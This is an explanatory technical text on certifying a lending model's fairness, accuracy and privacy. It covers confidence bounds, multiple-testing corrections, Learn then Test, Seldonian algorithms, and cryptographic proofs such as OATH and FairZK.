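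In small groups, the normal approximation and the bootstrap can be badly wrong. Suppose a model refuses all ten held-out applicants from some group. The observed approval rate p is zero, so p(1 − p) is also zero, and the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of zero width. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample contains only refusals. The exact method gives an upper bound of 26% for the group's true approval rate.

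*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Adult census data, in a group with only two people. The normal approximation and the bootstrap both put the gap between this group and everyone else between −0.204 and −0.192. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gave a range from −0.190 to 0.488. That range better reflects the uncertainty, but with two people it depends mostly on the prior. With a prior based on the training data, the range became as narrow as −0.195 to 0.000. A checker who uses a Bayesian bound to certify a small group should make sure that the group doesn't pass just because of the prior.

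### Small and intersecting groups

Groups shrink quickly when an audit combines attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity. Ferrara and colleagues propose a test that adapts to group size. It counts the positive and negative predictions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the normal approximation. Otherwise, it uses the Bayesian calculation. On Adult, it found 1,097 violations over 20 random splits of the data. Lowering the cut-off from 30 to 1 raised the number to 1,159, and the extra ones are probably false alarms from small groups.

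This test's null hypothesis is zero disparity, so it can detect unfairness but can't certify fairness. In very small groups it can't detect unfairness either. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, the test can't find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the model refuses all of them. Certifying that disparity is within a limit of 0.05 takes far more people. At approval rates near 50%, a group with fewer than about 270 held-out members can't pass even if its measured gap is zero.

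*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this test by replacing the yes-or-no result with a score called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval for a group's gap. If the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, the score is 0.04. If it includes zero, the score is 0. Averaging the scores over all the groups gives a single figure for comparing models.

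The same paper introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalises disparities too large to be explained by chance. On Adult, with 228 intersecting groups averaging about 20 training records each, SAFER predicted outcomes better than a method that penalised every measured gap, when both had at least halved the average significant excess. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, almost no disparity was statistically detectable, and SAFER left the model's predictions nearly as good as without a fairness penalty. When the researchers removed the significance threshold, a strong penalty made the predictions about as uninformative as giving everyone a 50% probability.

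If the score is used for certification, though, a developer could improve it by testing on fewer people, because less held-out data means wider intervals, which can only lower the score. As the paper acknowledges, a zero score means only that the data can't confirm a disparity, and SAFER then does little to reduce a real disparity in a small group. To certify a limit, a checker should instead use the end of the interval farthest from zero.

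When an audit covers many groups, some will look good or bad by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold for all the groups at once, even if the groups overlap. They draw bootstrap samples, record how far each group's estimate moves, and keep the largest movement in each sample. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the margin of error. The smallest groups' estimates vary the most and would make the margin much wider for every group, so they scale the movements by group size, with a minimum size below which the scaling stops.

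The method's guarantee holds only for large samples. In one simulation, all the bounds should have held together in 90% of trials, but they did so in 84% with 100 records, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600. With 200 records, the method certified only 27% of the groups that truly met a given limit, compared with 74% with 1,600 records.

Cherian and Candès apply a looser standard to flagging a disparity than to certifying that a group's disparity is acceptable, because they consider a false certificate more harmful. On the Compas dataset, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, and allowed about 10% of their findings to be wrong. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. To search for groups not named in advance, they suggest finding them in one half of the held-out data and testing them on the other half.

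If a checker requires every group to meet the limit, it can test each group at the 5% level without correcting for the number of groups. An unfair model can pass only if the group over the limit passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction is necessary when the checker issues a separate certificate for each group, because the bounds must then hold for all groups at once. However, good models often fail when every group has to pass. If ten groups each have an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

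### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

The final check needs applicants whose results nobody has used to change the model. Suppose the lender's developer sees the gap of 0.03 and adjusts B's cut-off until the gap on the same 2,000 applicants is zero. The upper bound is then 0.046, so the model passes, but the developer would have reached zero on this sample however unfair the original model was. After such an adjustment, the true gap would exceed 0.05 about 7% of the time, more than the permitted 5%. Trying many candidate models on the same sample can make this worse.

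Applicants who decline to state their group may differ from those who state it. Suppose another 60 held-out applicants left the question blank, and the model approved 30 of them and refused 30. If the 30 refused applicants all belong to B and the 30 approved applicants all belong to A, the measured gap rises from 0.03 to 0.07. Only 3% of the sample lacks a group label, but this worst case exceeds the limit even before the checker allows for sampling error.

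Random mistakes in the group labels usually make disparity look smaller, because they mix the groups together. If the records assign 10% of each group to the other, 31% of the people recorded as B belong to A. A true gap of 0.07 then appears as 0.047, and a larger sample makes the checker more confident in that figure without correcting it.

Measuring accuracy requires knowing which applicants would have repaid, but a lender normally learns this only about people who received a loan. It has to estimate the outcome for applicants it refused, and those estimates may be wrong. If just 12 of the 1,640 predictions counted as correct were actually wrong, the lower bound on the model's accuracy would fall below 0.80.

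Biased outcome records can also make an unfair model look accurate. If the lender recorded late payments as defaults more often for people in B, a model that learned this pattern would match the records and score well. The same records would distort the equal opportunity measurement, because they would count some of B's good borrowers as defaulters. They wouldn't affect the demographic parity measurement, which doesn't use outcomes.

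### A changed population

A certificate based on today's applicants may not hold for next year's. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tests this problem on models that predict income. The researchers trained the models on data from California, chose the settings using data from three other states, and measured disparity in 11 more. They used two standard methods, one that built fairness into training and one that corrected the model after training. The models from both methods exceeded the disparity target in all 11 states.

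One response is to calculate the worst result over every population that is close enough to the original. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*. They measure closeness by the Hellinger distance. For populations divided into categories with shares pᵢ and qᵢ, it is

√(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. A distance of 0.1 is enough to change a category's share from 50% to 64%.

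The certificate is an upper limit on the model's error. It covers only nearby populations in which all groups have the same base rates, and in such a population a limit on error can also limit disparity. Suppose the model is wrong about at most 5% of the people in each combination of group and outcome. It then approves at least 95% of the good borrowers in each group and at most 5% of the bad ones, so neither rate can differ between groups by more than 0.05. Because the base rates are equal, the overall approval rates can't differ by more than 0.05 either.

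This argument is little use to the lender. A model with an overall error of 18% can't have an error of 5% or less in every combination of group and outcome, so its error would have to be much lower before the argument could certify its disparity. The certificate also doesn't apply to the lender's real applicants if base rates differ between groups. There may be no population with equal base rates close enough to consider. For two equally large groups with repayment rates of 60% and 30%, the nearest such population is at a distance of about 0.108, so no certificate exists for a maximum distance of 0.1.

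The certificate's tightness depends on what may change. If only the shares of the different groups and outcomes change, Kang and colleagues prove that some allowed population reaches the limit exactly. If applicants within each group can change too, they use a general formula that isn't guaranteed to be tight. For a whole population with an 18% error, without the restriction to equal base rates, that formula allows the error to reach 30% at a distance of 0.1, which would reduce accuracy from 0.82 to 0.70. Even at a distance of about 0.018, accuracy could drop to the floor of 0.80.

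These figures are so pessimistic because the nearby populations include one with more of the people the model misjudges. Real changes are rarely that bad. Kang and colleagues generated 30,000 random populations for comparison. The certificate was close to the worst result among these when only the shares changed, and looser when everything could change.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) limits the disparity itself. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far applicants' features would have to move to turn one population into another. In its strictest form, no applicant can move more than a fixed amount, so only decisions close to the cut-off can change. If 3% of A is just below the cut-off and 3% of B just above it, small changes in income could move all of them across and widen the lender's gap from 0.03 to 0.09. The method assumes that the group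 and outcome labels are correct and that their shares stay the same, so it doesn't cover a recession in which more people default.

Both certificates require the checker to choose a distance, and the checker can't tell from the data how much the population will change. Repeated measurement is more practical for the lender, who can check approval rates on new applicants every few months. A fall in accuracy takes longer to notice, because the lender has to wait for loans to be repaid or default.

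### When the measurement must be private

Publishing exact counts from the held-out data can expose the people in it, so the checker can add noise to the counts first. The checker counts applicants by group, decision and whether the decision was correct, which gives a table of eight cells. Each person affects only one cell, so adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to every cell makes the whole table ε-differentially private. The checker then calculates disparity and accuracy from the noisy table.

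The checker has to include this noise in the margin of error. For the lender's sample, it has these effects if the noisy table happens to give the same measured values of 0.03 and 0.82:

| Privacy budget for the table | Disparity at most | Accuracy at least |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.076 | 0.806 |
| ε = 1 | 0.076 | 0.806 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.796 |

The noise is much smaller than the sampling error at ε = 1 but larger at ε = 0.1, where the model no longer meets the accuracy threshold. Each new table about the same held-out applicants adds to their privacy loss.

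The check needs much more data if applicants randomize their own group labels before the lender sees them, as in the method that Ghoukasian and Asoodeh studied. With two equally large groups and ε = 1, a true gap of 0.10 appears as about 0.046, which would seem to meet the lender's limit. The checker can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.46, but the margin of error grows by the same factor, so the lender would need almost five times as many applicants to reach the same precision.

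## Combining the checks into one verdict

The privacy check produces a proved upper bound on ε, while the disparity and accuracy checks produce bounds that are wrong for a small share of samples. The lender needs to combine these three results into a single decision about whether to release the model. It allows a model that misses a threshold to pass at most 5% of the time.

### One model and several thresholds

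Suppose the lender checks only one model, chosen before anyone looked at the held-out applicants. The lender can test each threshold separately, with a 5% chance of a wrong pass in each test, and release the model only if it passes every test. The chance of releasing a model that misses a threshold is still at most 5%, however many thresholds there are.

A bad model misses at least one threshold, for example the disparity limit. The lender releases it only if it passes the disparity test, and a model that exceeds the limit passes that test at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass other tests as well cannot raise this chance. The same reasoning applies to whichever threshold the model misses.

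The argument doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so the lender can use the same applicants for both. The verdict can also include the privacy check, which has no sampling error because it relies on a proof that ε is at most 1 rather than on a sample. The proof may still rest on a false assumption about the code.

In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) proposed this rule for inspecting products. Statisticians now call it the intersection–union test. Upholstery fabric, for example, has to be strong, keep its colour and resist fire, and the buyer wants to limit the risk of accepting fabric that fails any of these requirements. The tests need no correction because the lender makes only one claim, that the model meets every threshold, as with a disparity limit that covers several groups.

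The rule gives the least protection when a model just misses one threshold and easily meets the others. If the true disparity is 0.051 and the accuracy is 0.95, the model almost always passes the accuracy test, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the disparity test. Berger proves that for one-sided limits, such as a minimum strength, the chance of a wrong pass in this worst case is exactly 5%, so the lender can't use looser tests. The disparity limit has two sides because the gap can favour either group. With the lender's 2,000 applicants, a model whose true gap is just over 0.05 would pass on both sides only about 2.5% of the time.

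The same rule can also be stated with p-values. Here, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the model only just missed the threshold. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) prove in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* that the largest of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for the whole set of limits. The lender's p-values are about 0.24 for disparity and 0.01 for accuracy. The combined value is therefore 0.24, far above the permitted 0.05, because the strong accuracy result can't compensate for the weak disparity result.

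### How often good models fail

Requiring a model to pass every test also makes it harder for good models to pass. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing two tests and a 51% chance of passing three. Tests on the same applicants may not be independent, but the chance of passing both tests in a pair is still between 60% and 80%.

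For a model to have an 80% chance of passing both tests, it must have about an 89% chance of passing each one. If the lender's model really has a disparity of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.82, the disparity test needs about 32,000 applicants instead of 24,000, and the accuracy test needs about 3,100 applicants with known outcomes. With the current 2,000, the model would pass the accuracy test only about three-quarters of the time.

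A different rule may not help. Berger shows that under certain conditions, again with one-sided limits, no other sensible rule with the same risk of a wrong pass accepts good products more often. Here, a rule is sensible if accepting one set of results means it also accepts any set at least as good on every measure. When those conditions hold, the lender has to collect more data or train a model that meets the limits by a wider margin.

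### Testing many candidates

The 5% guarantee no longer holds if the lender tests several models and releases one that passes. If it tests 20 bad models on separate samples, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Choosing the candidate with the best result makes the problem easy to miss. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that this choice favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. Suppose all 20 models have a true accuracy just under 0.80, and the lender measures each on a separate sample of 2,000 applicants. The best measured accuracy would be about 0.817 on average, which is high enough to pass.

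The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 models may then pass wrongly only 0.25% of the time, so the chance that at least one does can't exceed 5%, even if all the tests use the same applicants. The margin grows from 1.645 to about 2.81 standard errors. This lowers the bound on the lender's accuracy from 0.806 to 0.796, so a model that passed the accuracy test on its own now fails.

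The lender divides the significance level by the number of models alone, because the intersection–union test gives each model a single result however many thresholds it covers. The model's measured accuracy of 0.82 would still pass after a correction for five candidates, but not for six.

The lender could also use half of the applicants to choose a candidate and test only that one on the other half. Halving the test sample widens the margin by a factor of about 1.41, almost exactly as much as correcting for five candidates. Correcting on the full sample is therefore better with fewer than five candidates, and splitting the sample is better with more, provided that the first half leads the lender to a good candidate.

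A retrained model counts as another candidate even if only the random seed has changed, and so does the same model with a new cut-off score.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned these ideas into a general method for choosing the settings of a finished model. A lender could use it to choose how far to move the cut-offs for two groups:

1. List the settings to consider, before looking at the test data.
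2. For each setting, start from the hypothesis that it breaks a limit, and calculate a p-value. With several limits, use the largest p-value.
3. Apply a correction that keeps the chance of passing even one bad setting below 5%.
4. Keep every setting that passes. If none does, release nothing.

There is at least a 95% probability that every setting the lender keeps meets the limits. The lender can therefore choose among them however it likes, even by comparing the settings' profits on the same applicants.

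The Bonferroni correction works in step 3 but is very strict when the list is long. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed sequence testing often let many more good settings pass. The lender puts the settings in order in advance, most promising first, and tests each at the full 5% level until one fails. Because testing stops at the first failure, the lender can pass a bad setting only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence. That happens at most 5% of the time, so no correction is needed. If the order is poor, though, the first setting may fail, and then the lender never tests the rest. It can reduce this risk by starting at several places in the list and dividing the 5% among them.

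The method accepts any valid p-value. For average losses such as the error rate, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a formula that holds for every sample size without relying on the normal approximation. For the lender's accuracy, it gives a p-value of about 0.035 instead of 0.01. The model would still pass if it were the only candidate, but it would fail after a correction for just two candidates.

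The list has a natural order when risk falls steadily from one end to the other. But the lender has limits on both disparity and accuracy. The strongest correction for disparity may lower accuracy too much, and the weakest may leave too large a gap, so the best place to start is probably somewhere in the middle.

### Pareto Testing

Pareto Testing, the method of Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, finds a good order by splitting the held-out data:

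1. On the first half, measure every candidate and keep only those on the frontier.
2. Still on the first half, calculate each remaining candidate's combined p-value and sort the candidates from lowest to highest.
3. On the second half, test them in that order and stop at the first failure.
4. From those that passed, choose the best on whatever the limits don't cover, such as cost.

The second half plays no part in choosing the order, so the proof for fixed sequence testing still applies.

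Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used the method to speed up BERT, a language model, on five text classification tasks. They could make BERT ignore unimportant words, stop after fewer layers or drop some of its internal components. Combining these options gave 6,480 settings. With that many, a Bonferroni correction at a total error of 10% would require a p-value below about 0.000015. They set a limit on the loss of accuracy, allowed a 10% chance of exceeding it and repeated each experiment on 50 to 100 random splits of the data.

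In the results shown for one task, methods that chose the best-looking setting without correcting for the search broke the limit more than 10% of the time. Pareto Testing and the other corrected methods stayed below 10%. The correction sacrificed little speed. For film reviews with a permitted accuracy loss of 0.05, Pareto Testing cut computation by a factor of 4.8, compared with 2.0 for an earlier method that also split the data but did not consider computation when choosing the testing order. The two methods were closer on other tasks, such as matching questions with answers, where the factors were 1.59 and 1.50.

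Another experiment is closer to the lender's problem because it limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst category. A strict limit on the average determined which settings passed, but as the researchers loosened it, the worst-category limit became the deciding one. A lender with a floor for each group should expect the same, and loosening a limit that a model already meets won't help it pass. These experiments didn't include a privacy budget or a disparity between groups of people, but the proof covers any limit with a valid p-value.

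### Seldonian algorithms

The methods above choose among settings of a model that already exists. A Seldonian algorithm includes the training as well and tests only one candidate. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named the approach after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They require an algorithm a to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α,

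where D is the random data it receives, a(D) is the model it returns and α is the permitted chance of error. The function g measures bad behaviour. For the lender, it could be the disparity minus 0.05, which is positive only when the model breaks the limit. A typical Seldonian classifier works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
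3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The algorithm doesn't try a second candidate on the same test data, because every further test would give a bad model another chance to pass (*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, 2025).

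Returning no solution never counts as an error, so an algorithm that always returned none would satisfy the definition. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) points out that such an algorithm would be useless. Anyone assessing a Seldonian method should therefore look at how often it returns a model as well as how often that model is bad.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on the records of 43,303 students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. The researchers also ran 200 simulations of insulin treatment for diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed changes that caused more episodes of low blood sugar, while the Seldonian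 one never did. It found safe improvements with three to six months of data and otherwise kept the existing treatment.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) combines fairness limits with an accuracy floor. Its classifier, ELF, predicted whether young people leaving foster care would find full-time work. The long-term effects of ELF's predictions could be no worse than those of the existing model for either White or Black youths. The researchers allowed a 10% chance of error for each group and set the accuracy floor at 75%. They generated the long-term effects with a formula instead of observing them.

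Over 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke a fairness limit. The standard fairness methods in the comparison always broke at least one, because they were designed for other definitions of fairness. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the other methods. ELF never returned a model with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one 91% of the time with 4,096.

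The theorem of Weber and colleagues limits each of the two errors to 10% separately. Because the classifier has to pass both tests, the intersection–union argument also limits the total chance of breaking at least one limit to 10%, rather than the 20% obtained by adding the two errors. If a method is allowed to fail 10% of the time but never does, it is probably also rejecting some good models.

### MultiRisk and limits on the average

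*MultiRisk*, a more recent method, gives up the stated chance of error in return for tighter control. Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, designed it for filters that check a model's outputs in order of priority. A chatbot's answer might first get a score for harmfulness and then one for uncertainty. The first score above its cut-off triggers a fallback, such as refusing to answer, and each fallback has a cost. The algorithm sets the cut-offs one at a time:

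1. Choose the lowest first cut-off that keeps the average cost of the first fallback within its budget on the test examples, counting one imaginary extra example with the highest possible cost.
2. Fix a cautious version of that cut-off and choose the second one in the same way.
3. Continue until every filter has a cut-off.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on a language model with two limits related to harmful content and one related to uncertainty. They used 500 examples to set the cut-offs and 500 to measure the results, and averaged over ten random splits. All three measured values came close to their limits. By the researchers' measure, the answers were more helpful than with three versions of Learn then Test that used the Bonferroni correction. Pareto Testing would not have improved on Learn then Test, because every combination of cut-offs in this problem is on the Pareto frontier.

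The lender can't use MultiRisk for its verdict. The method keeps each risk within its limit only on average across random draws of the examples used to set the cut-offs, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular model meets the limits. FairDP's certificate has the same problem. MultiRisk also needs risks that are measured on individual cases and that fall as a cut-off rises, but a gap between two groups' approval rates can rise or fall. Finally, it assumes that some choice of cut-offs can meet every limit, which is one of the things the lender needs to find out.

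### The model or the procedure

A 5% limit on wrong passes limits the share of bad models that pass. The chance that a model that passed is good also depends on how many good models the developer usually produces, so it can be well below 95%. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 900 are bad. If the check passes 5% of the bad models and 80% of the good ones, 45 bad models and 80 good ones pass. The check has met its 5% limit, but 36% of the models that passed are bad.

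The verdict on disparity and accuracy should apply to the model the lender releases, because applicants will face that model rather than an average over all the models training might have produced. The verdict on privacy has to cover the whole procedure, including rejected candidates, because ε is a property of the procedure rather than of a single model.

If the lender retrains every year, each new model needs its own disparity and accuracy tests. The privacy proof may remain valid for each run, but the total privacy loss grows for borrowers whose records the lender reuses.

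### Wording the statement

A statement that the lender is "95% confident that the model meets all three requirements" would be wrong in two ways. It gives the model a probability of being good, which the tests don't provide, and it applies that probability to a proof that has no sampling error. If the evidence were complete, the lender could write:

> Training and model selection satisfied differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each borrower, assuming the code ran as the logs show. The final model passed tests of disparity and accuracy on applicants held out from training and model selection. A model with a disparity above 0.05 or an accuracy below 0.80 would pass both tests at most about 5% of the time.

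The first sentence includes the condition the proof depends on, because confidence levels don't account for coding errors. The last sentence uses "about" because the tests use the normal approximation. The statement should also include the sample sizes, the number of candidates tested and the population the applicants came from.

The two small probabilities need separate explanations, and their sum has no useful meaning. The privacy parameter δ limits the chance of failing to protect a borrower's privacy, while the 5% limits the chance that the checker passes a model that should fail. Papers on Learn then Test and Seldonian algorithms use δ for the second probability, so readers could easily confuse the two.

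The lender can also require a privacy audit and reject any model for which an attack shows ε above 1. This can't increase the chance of wrongly passing a model, but an audit at 95% confidence may wrongly reject a model up to 5% of the time.

### When no model passes

A failure can mean that the model breaks a limit or that there is too little data to tell. If the lower bound on disparity is above 0.05, the lender needs a different model. If only the upper bound is above 0.05, data from more applicants may be enough.

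The lender can't keep adding applicants and repeating the test until the model passes, because each attempt is another chance of a wrong pass. If it expects to need two rounds, it can allow a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass in each. It should use only new applicants in the second round, because combining them with the old ones would require a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

The lender may not be able to train another model. Its limit of ε = 1 covers the whole procedure, so if the first run used all of it, a second run on the same borrowers' records would exceed the limit. A lender that wants a second attempt has to reserve part of the privacy budget from the start, which means adding more noise to the first model.

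In the meantime, the lender can keep its existing system, but should measure it against the same limits before relying on it. Loan officers or an older model may have a larger disparity than the model that failed.

Prinster and colleagues offer a compromise for users who already have a safe system. Their method limits how many times more likely the new system can be than the old one to take any action, and uses data from the old system to choose that limit. A strict limit almost reproduces the old system, while a loose one allows nearly all the changes. The guarantee again covers only the average risk, and the method suits systems that make partly random decisions. If the old rules always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the combined system will too, because the limit multiplies the old system's probability of accepting them, which is zero.

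Relaxing a threshold is legitimate only if the requirement set the order of priority beforehand. Under its own requirement, the lender won't release a model if none meets every threshold.

### The lender's verdict

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity at most 0.05 | measured at 0.03, upper bound 0.076 | not certified |
| ε at most 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, per borrower | the developer's statement | not certified |
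| Accuracy at least 0.80 | measured at 0.82, lower bound 0.806 | certified, if the lender tested no more than five candidates on these applicants |

The lender should not release the model. All three reported figures are within their limits, but only one has enough evidence behind it. The evidence also doesn't show that the model breaks a limit.

The lender should ask for the privacy evidence first, because checking it requires no new applicants. If the calculation, code and logs show that ε was above 1, or that training protected individual loans rather than borrowers, the lender has no reason to test this model again.

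If the privacy evidence is sound, the lender can repeat the disparity test on new applicants. The first test had about a 2.5% chance of passing a model over the limit, so a second test at the 2.5% level keeps the total chance within 5%. If the true gap is 0.03, the model has an 80% chance of passing with about 30,000 applicants.

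## Proving the result to someone who cannot see the model or the data

So far, we have assumed that the checker can run the model, read the training code and look at the held-out records. A regulator or a refused applicant usually can't do any of this. The lender treats its model as a trade secret, and privacy law may stop it from handing over borrowers' records. Even if the lender lets an auditor test a model, a pass doesn't show that the lender will use the same model for its next applicant.

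### Commitments, proofs and shared computation

The lender puts its model's parameters and a random number through a public function and publishes the short result, called a commitment. Nobody can work out the parameters from the commitment, and the lender can't later find a different model that matches it.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a lender could prove to an auditor that its committed model is right about at least 1,640 of 2,000 listed applicants. In many such proofs, the auditor sends random challenges, and a lender making a false claim has almost no chance of answering them all correctly. These proofs are slow because the lender has to prove the model's arithmetic as well as carry it out.

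Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets, while each party learns only the result. It often starts by splitting each secret into random parts. Suppose each applicant has a group code of 0 or 1, and sums wrap round to 0 at 100. An applicant with code 1 picks a random number, such as 37, sends it to the regulator and sends 64 to the lender. Each number looks random on its own, but their sum is 101, which wraps round to 1. To count the people with code 1, each party adds up the numbers it received, and the two totals are then added together.

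These tools prevent the check from leaking information, but the model's answers to applicants can still reveal something about the training records, so the tools don't replace differential privacy.

### Checking fairness with hidden group data or hidden test data

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) covers the case where a lender may need applicants' ethnicity to check for discrimination, but the applicants don't want the lender to have it. Applicants split their group codes between the lender and a regulator, as in the example above. The lender and regulator then jointly check the lender's secret model and calculate a hash of it, a short fingerprint that works much like a commitment. If an applicant later challenges a refusal, the lender and regulator jointly recompute the decision with the model that matches the hash.

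On a laptop, the fairness check took less than a second for datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, not counting preparation. Training a fair logistic regression model in the same way took 1 to 111 minutes. The method assumes that the lender and the regulator follow the protocol and don't pool their parts of the group codes. A lender that switches models is caught only if someone challenges a decision on which the two models differ.

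The check limits the covariance between group and score rather than measuring approval rates directly. This covariance is zero whenever the groups have the same average score, even if their approval rates differ. Suppose half of group A scores +1 and half scores −1, while 90% of group B scores +0.1 and 10% scores −0.9. Both averages are zero, but with a cut-off of zero, the model approves 50% of A and 90% of B.

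In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020) measure the disparity itself, using a method that works for any type of model. The regulator enters secret test data into the shared computation and the lender enters its model. If the model passes, the regulator signs the model's hash. For every later decision, the applicant and the lender run another shared computation that produces both the decision and the hash of the model used, which the applicant can compare with the signed hash. They estimate that hashing adds about 25% to the computing resources needed for a secure prediction, but they did not measure running times.

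The test allows for sampling error with a cautious formula that requires a lot of data. A face classifier with a measured disparity of only 0.007 failed on demographic parity at a limit of 0.05, because the formula required about 5,500 test images from each group and the smaller group had about 2,300. Only one of the six datasets, a set of coloured handwritten digits, produced a model that passed on demographic parity.

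### Proving the fairness of a committed model

Later systems use zero-knowledge proofs, so the lender can do most of the work alone. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes two that came before it. Confidential-PROFITT proves that the owner trained a decision tree or random forest with a particular fair algorithm. FairProof proves individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly whatever their group. This differs from a limit on disparity. FairProof took about four minutes per decision for a neural network with only 130 parameters.

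OATH itself checks the decisions that customers actually receive:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the disparity on a calibration dataset is within the limit.
2. Each customer receives a decision in the normal way and sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the answer. This takes about a quarter of a second.
3. Later, the lender proves that the disparity over all these decisions is within the limit.
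4. The auditor picks random decisions from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model produced it and that it matches the customer's commitment.

The random checks work because a lender has to falsify many records to change the measured disparity much. To change it by x, the lender must falsify at least a share x/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks ν decisions per group, the chance of catching the lender is at least

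1 − (1 − x/2)^ν.

With 3,800 checks per group, a lender that hides 0.01 of disparity has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. A lender that hides 0.001 has up to a 15% chance, but such a small change matters only when the model is very close to the limit.

For logistic regression, the final audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For an image classifier with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate roughly 112 days, because the lender has to prove about 18,000 model outputs at nine minutes each. This total hardly grows with the number of customers. OATH also assumes that every customer is real and reports their group truthfully, since a lender could otherwise invent applicants to balance the approval rates. The published version sets a separate cut-off for each group, so it doesn't suit a lender that isn't allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

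Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid proving individual predictions. They prove an upper bound on disparity, which they calculate from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population. For logistic regression with weights wᵢ, the bound is

¼ · |Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ| + ½ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|Rᵢ,

where dᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for feature i, and Rᵢ is the furthest that anyone's value lies from their group's average. This is fast to prove. A neural network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds.

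The bound is too loose for the lender. If a model has one feature with a weight of 1, and values lie up to 3 from the average, the second term alone is 1.5, even if the two groups are identical. Every bound that Zhang and colleagues report for their test models is above 1, the largest disparity possible. They suggest using the bound as a score to compare models of the same design, but it can be unreliable for that too. Two of their neural networks for the Adult dataset had similar scores, 57 and 55, although their disparities were 0.095 and 0.007.

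### Proving that training was private

An outsider can't settle the privacy claim by testing the training program. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger in the program, based on a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The program then behaves like a private one in every test that an auditor could realistically run, but it exposes the training data to anyone who has the signing key. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the training steps.

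In Confidential-DPproof, the owner of a model trained with DP-SGD commits to the training records and proves in zero knowledge that it clipped the gradients and added the noise correctly. According to Bell and colleagues, the proof took about 100 hours for a logistic regression model on MNIST, because it has to cover nearly every training step.

A training method that is easier to verify reduced the time to about three hours. It solves a series of problems, the first on half of the records, the next on a quarter, and so on. Each problem includes a penalty for moving far from the previous solution, and the method adds Gaussian noise to each solution. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, this takes 16 rounds.

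At the best solution, the gradients of the prediction error and the penalty add up to zero, so for each solution the lender only has to prove that their sum is close to zero, not how it found the solution. The penalty ensures that one person's record can move the best solution only slightly, which limits the noise needed. Each record appears in only one round, so the whole proof needs just one gradient per record, while ordinary training usually goes through the data many times.

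The method works only for convex problems, such as logistic regression, in which any point with a zero gradient is an optimal solution. Neural networks don't have this property. The theory allows a proof that anyone can check, but the version Bell and colleagues timed convinces only the auditor who takes part.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | limited covariance between group and score | logistic regression | under 1 second |
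| Segal and colleagues | disparity on secret test data | any, in principle | not measured |
| Confidential-PROFITT | use of a particular fair training algorithm | decision trees and random forests | 0.0005 seconds per customer, plus a proof for each decision |
| FairProof | individual fairness of each decision | 130 parameters | 4 minutes per decision |
| OATH | disparity of the decisions customers received | 42.5 million parameters (estimate) | 83 minutes for logistic regression, about 112 days for the largest |
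| FairZK | an upper bound on disparity | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | correct DP-SGD training | logistic regression | about 100 hours |
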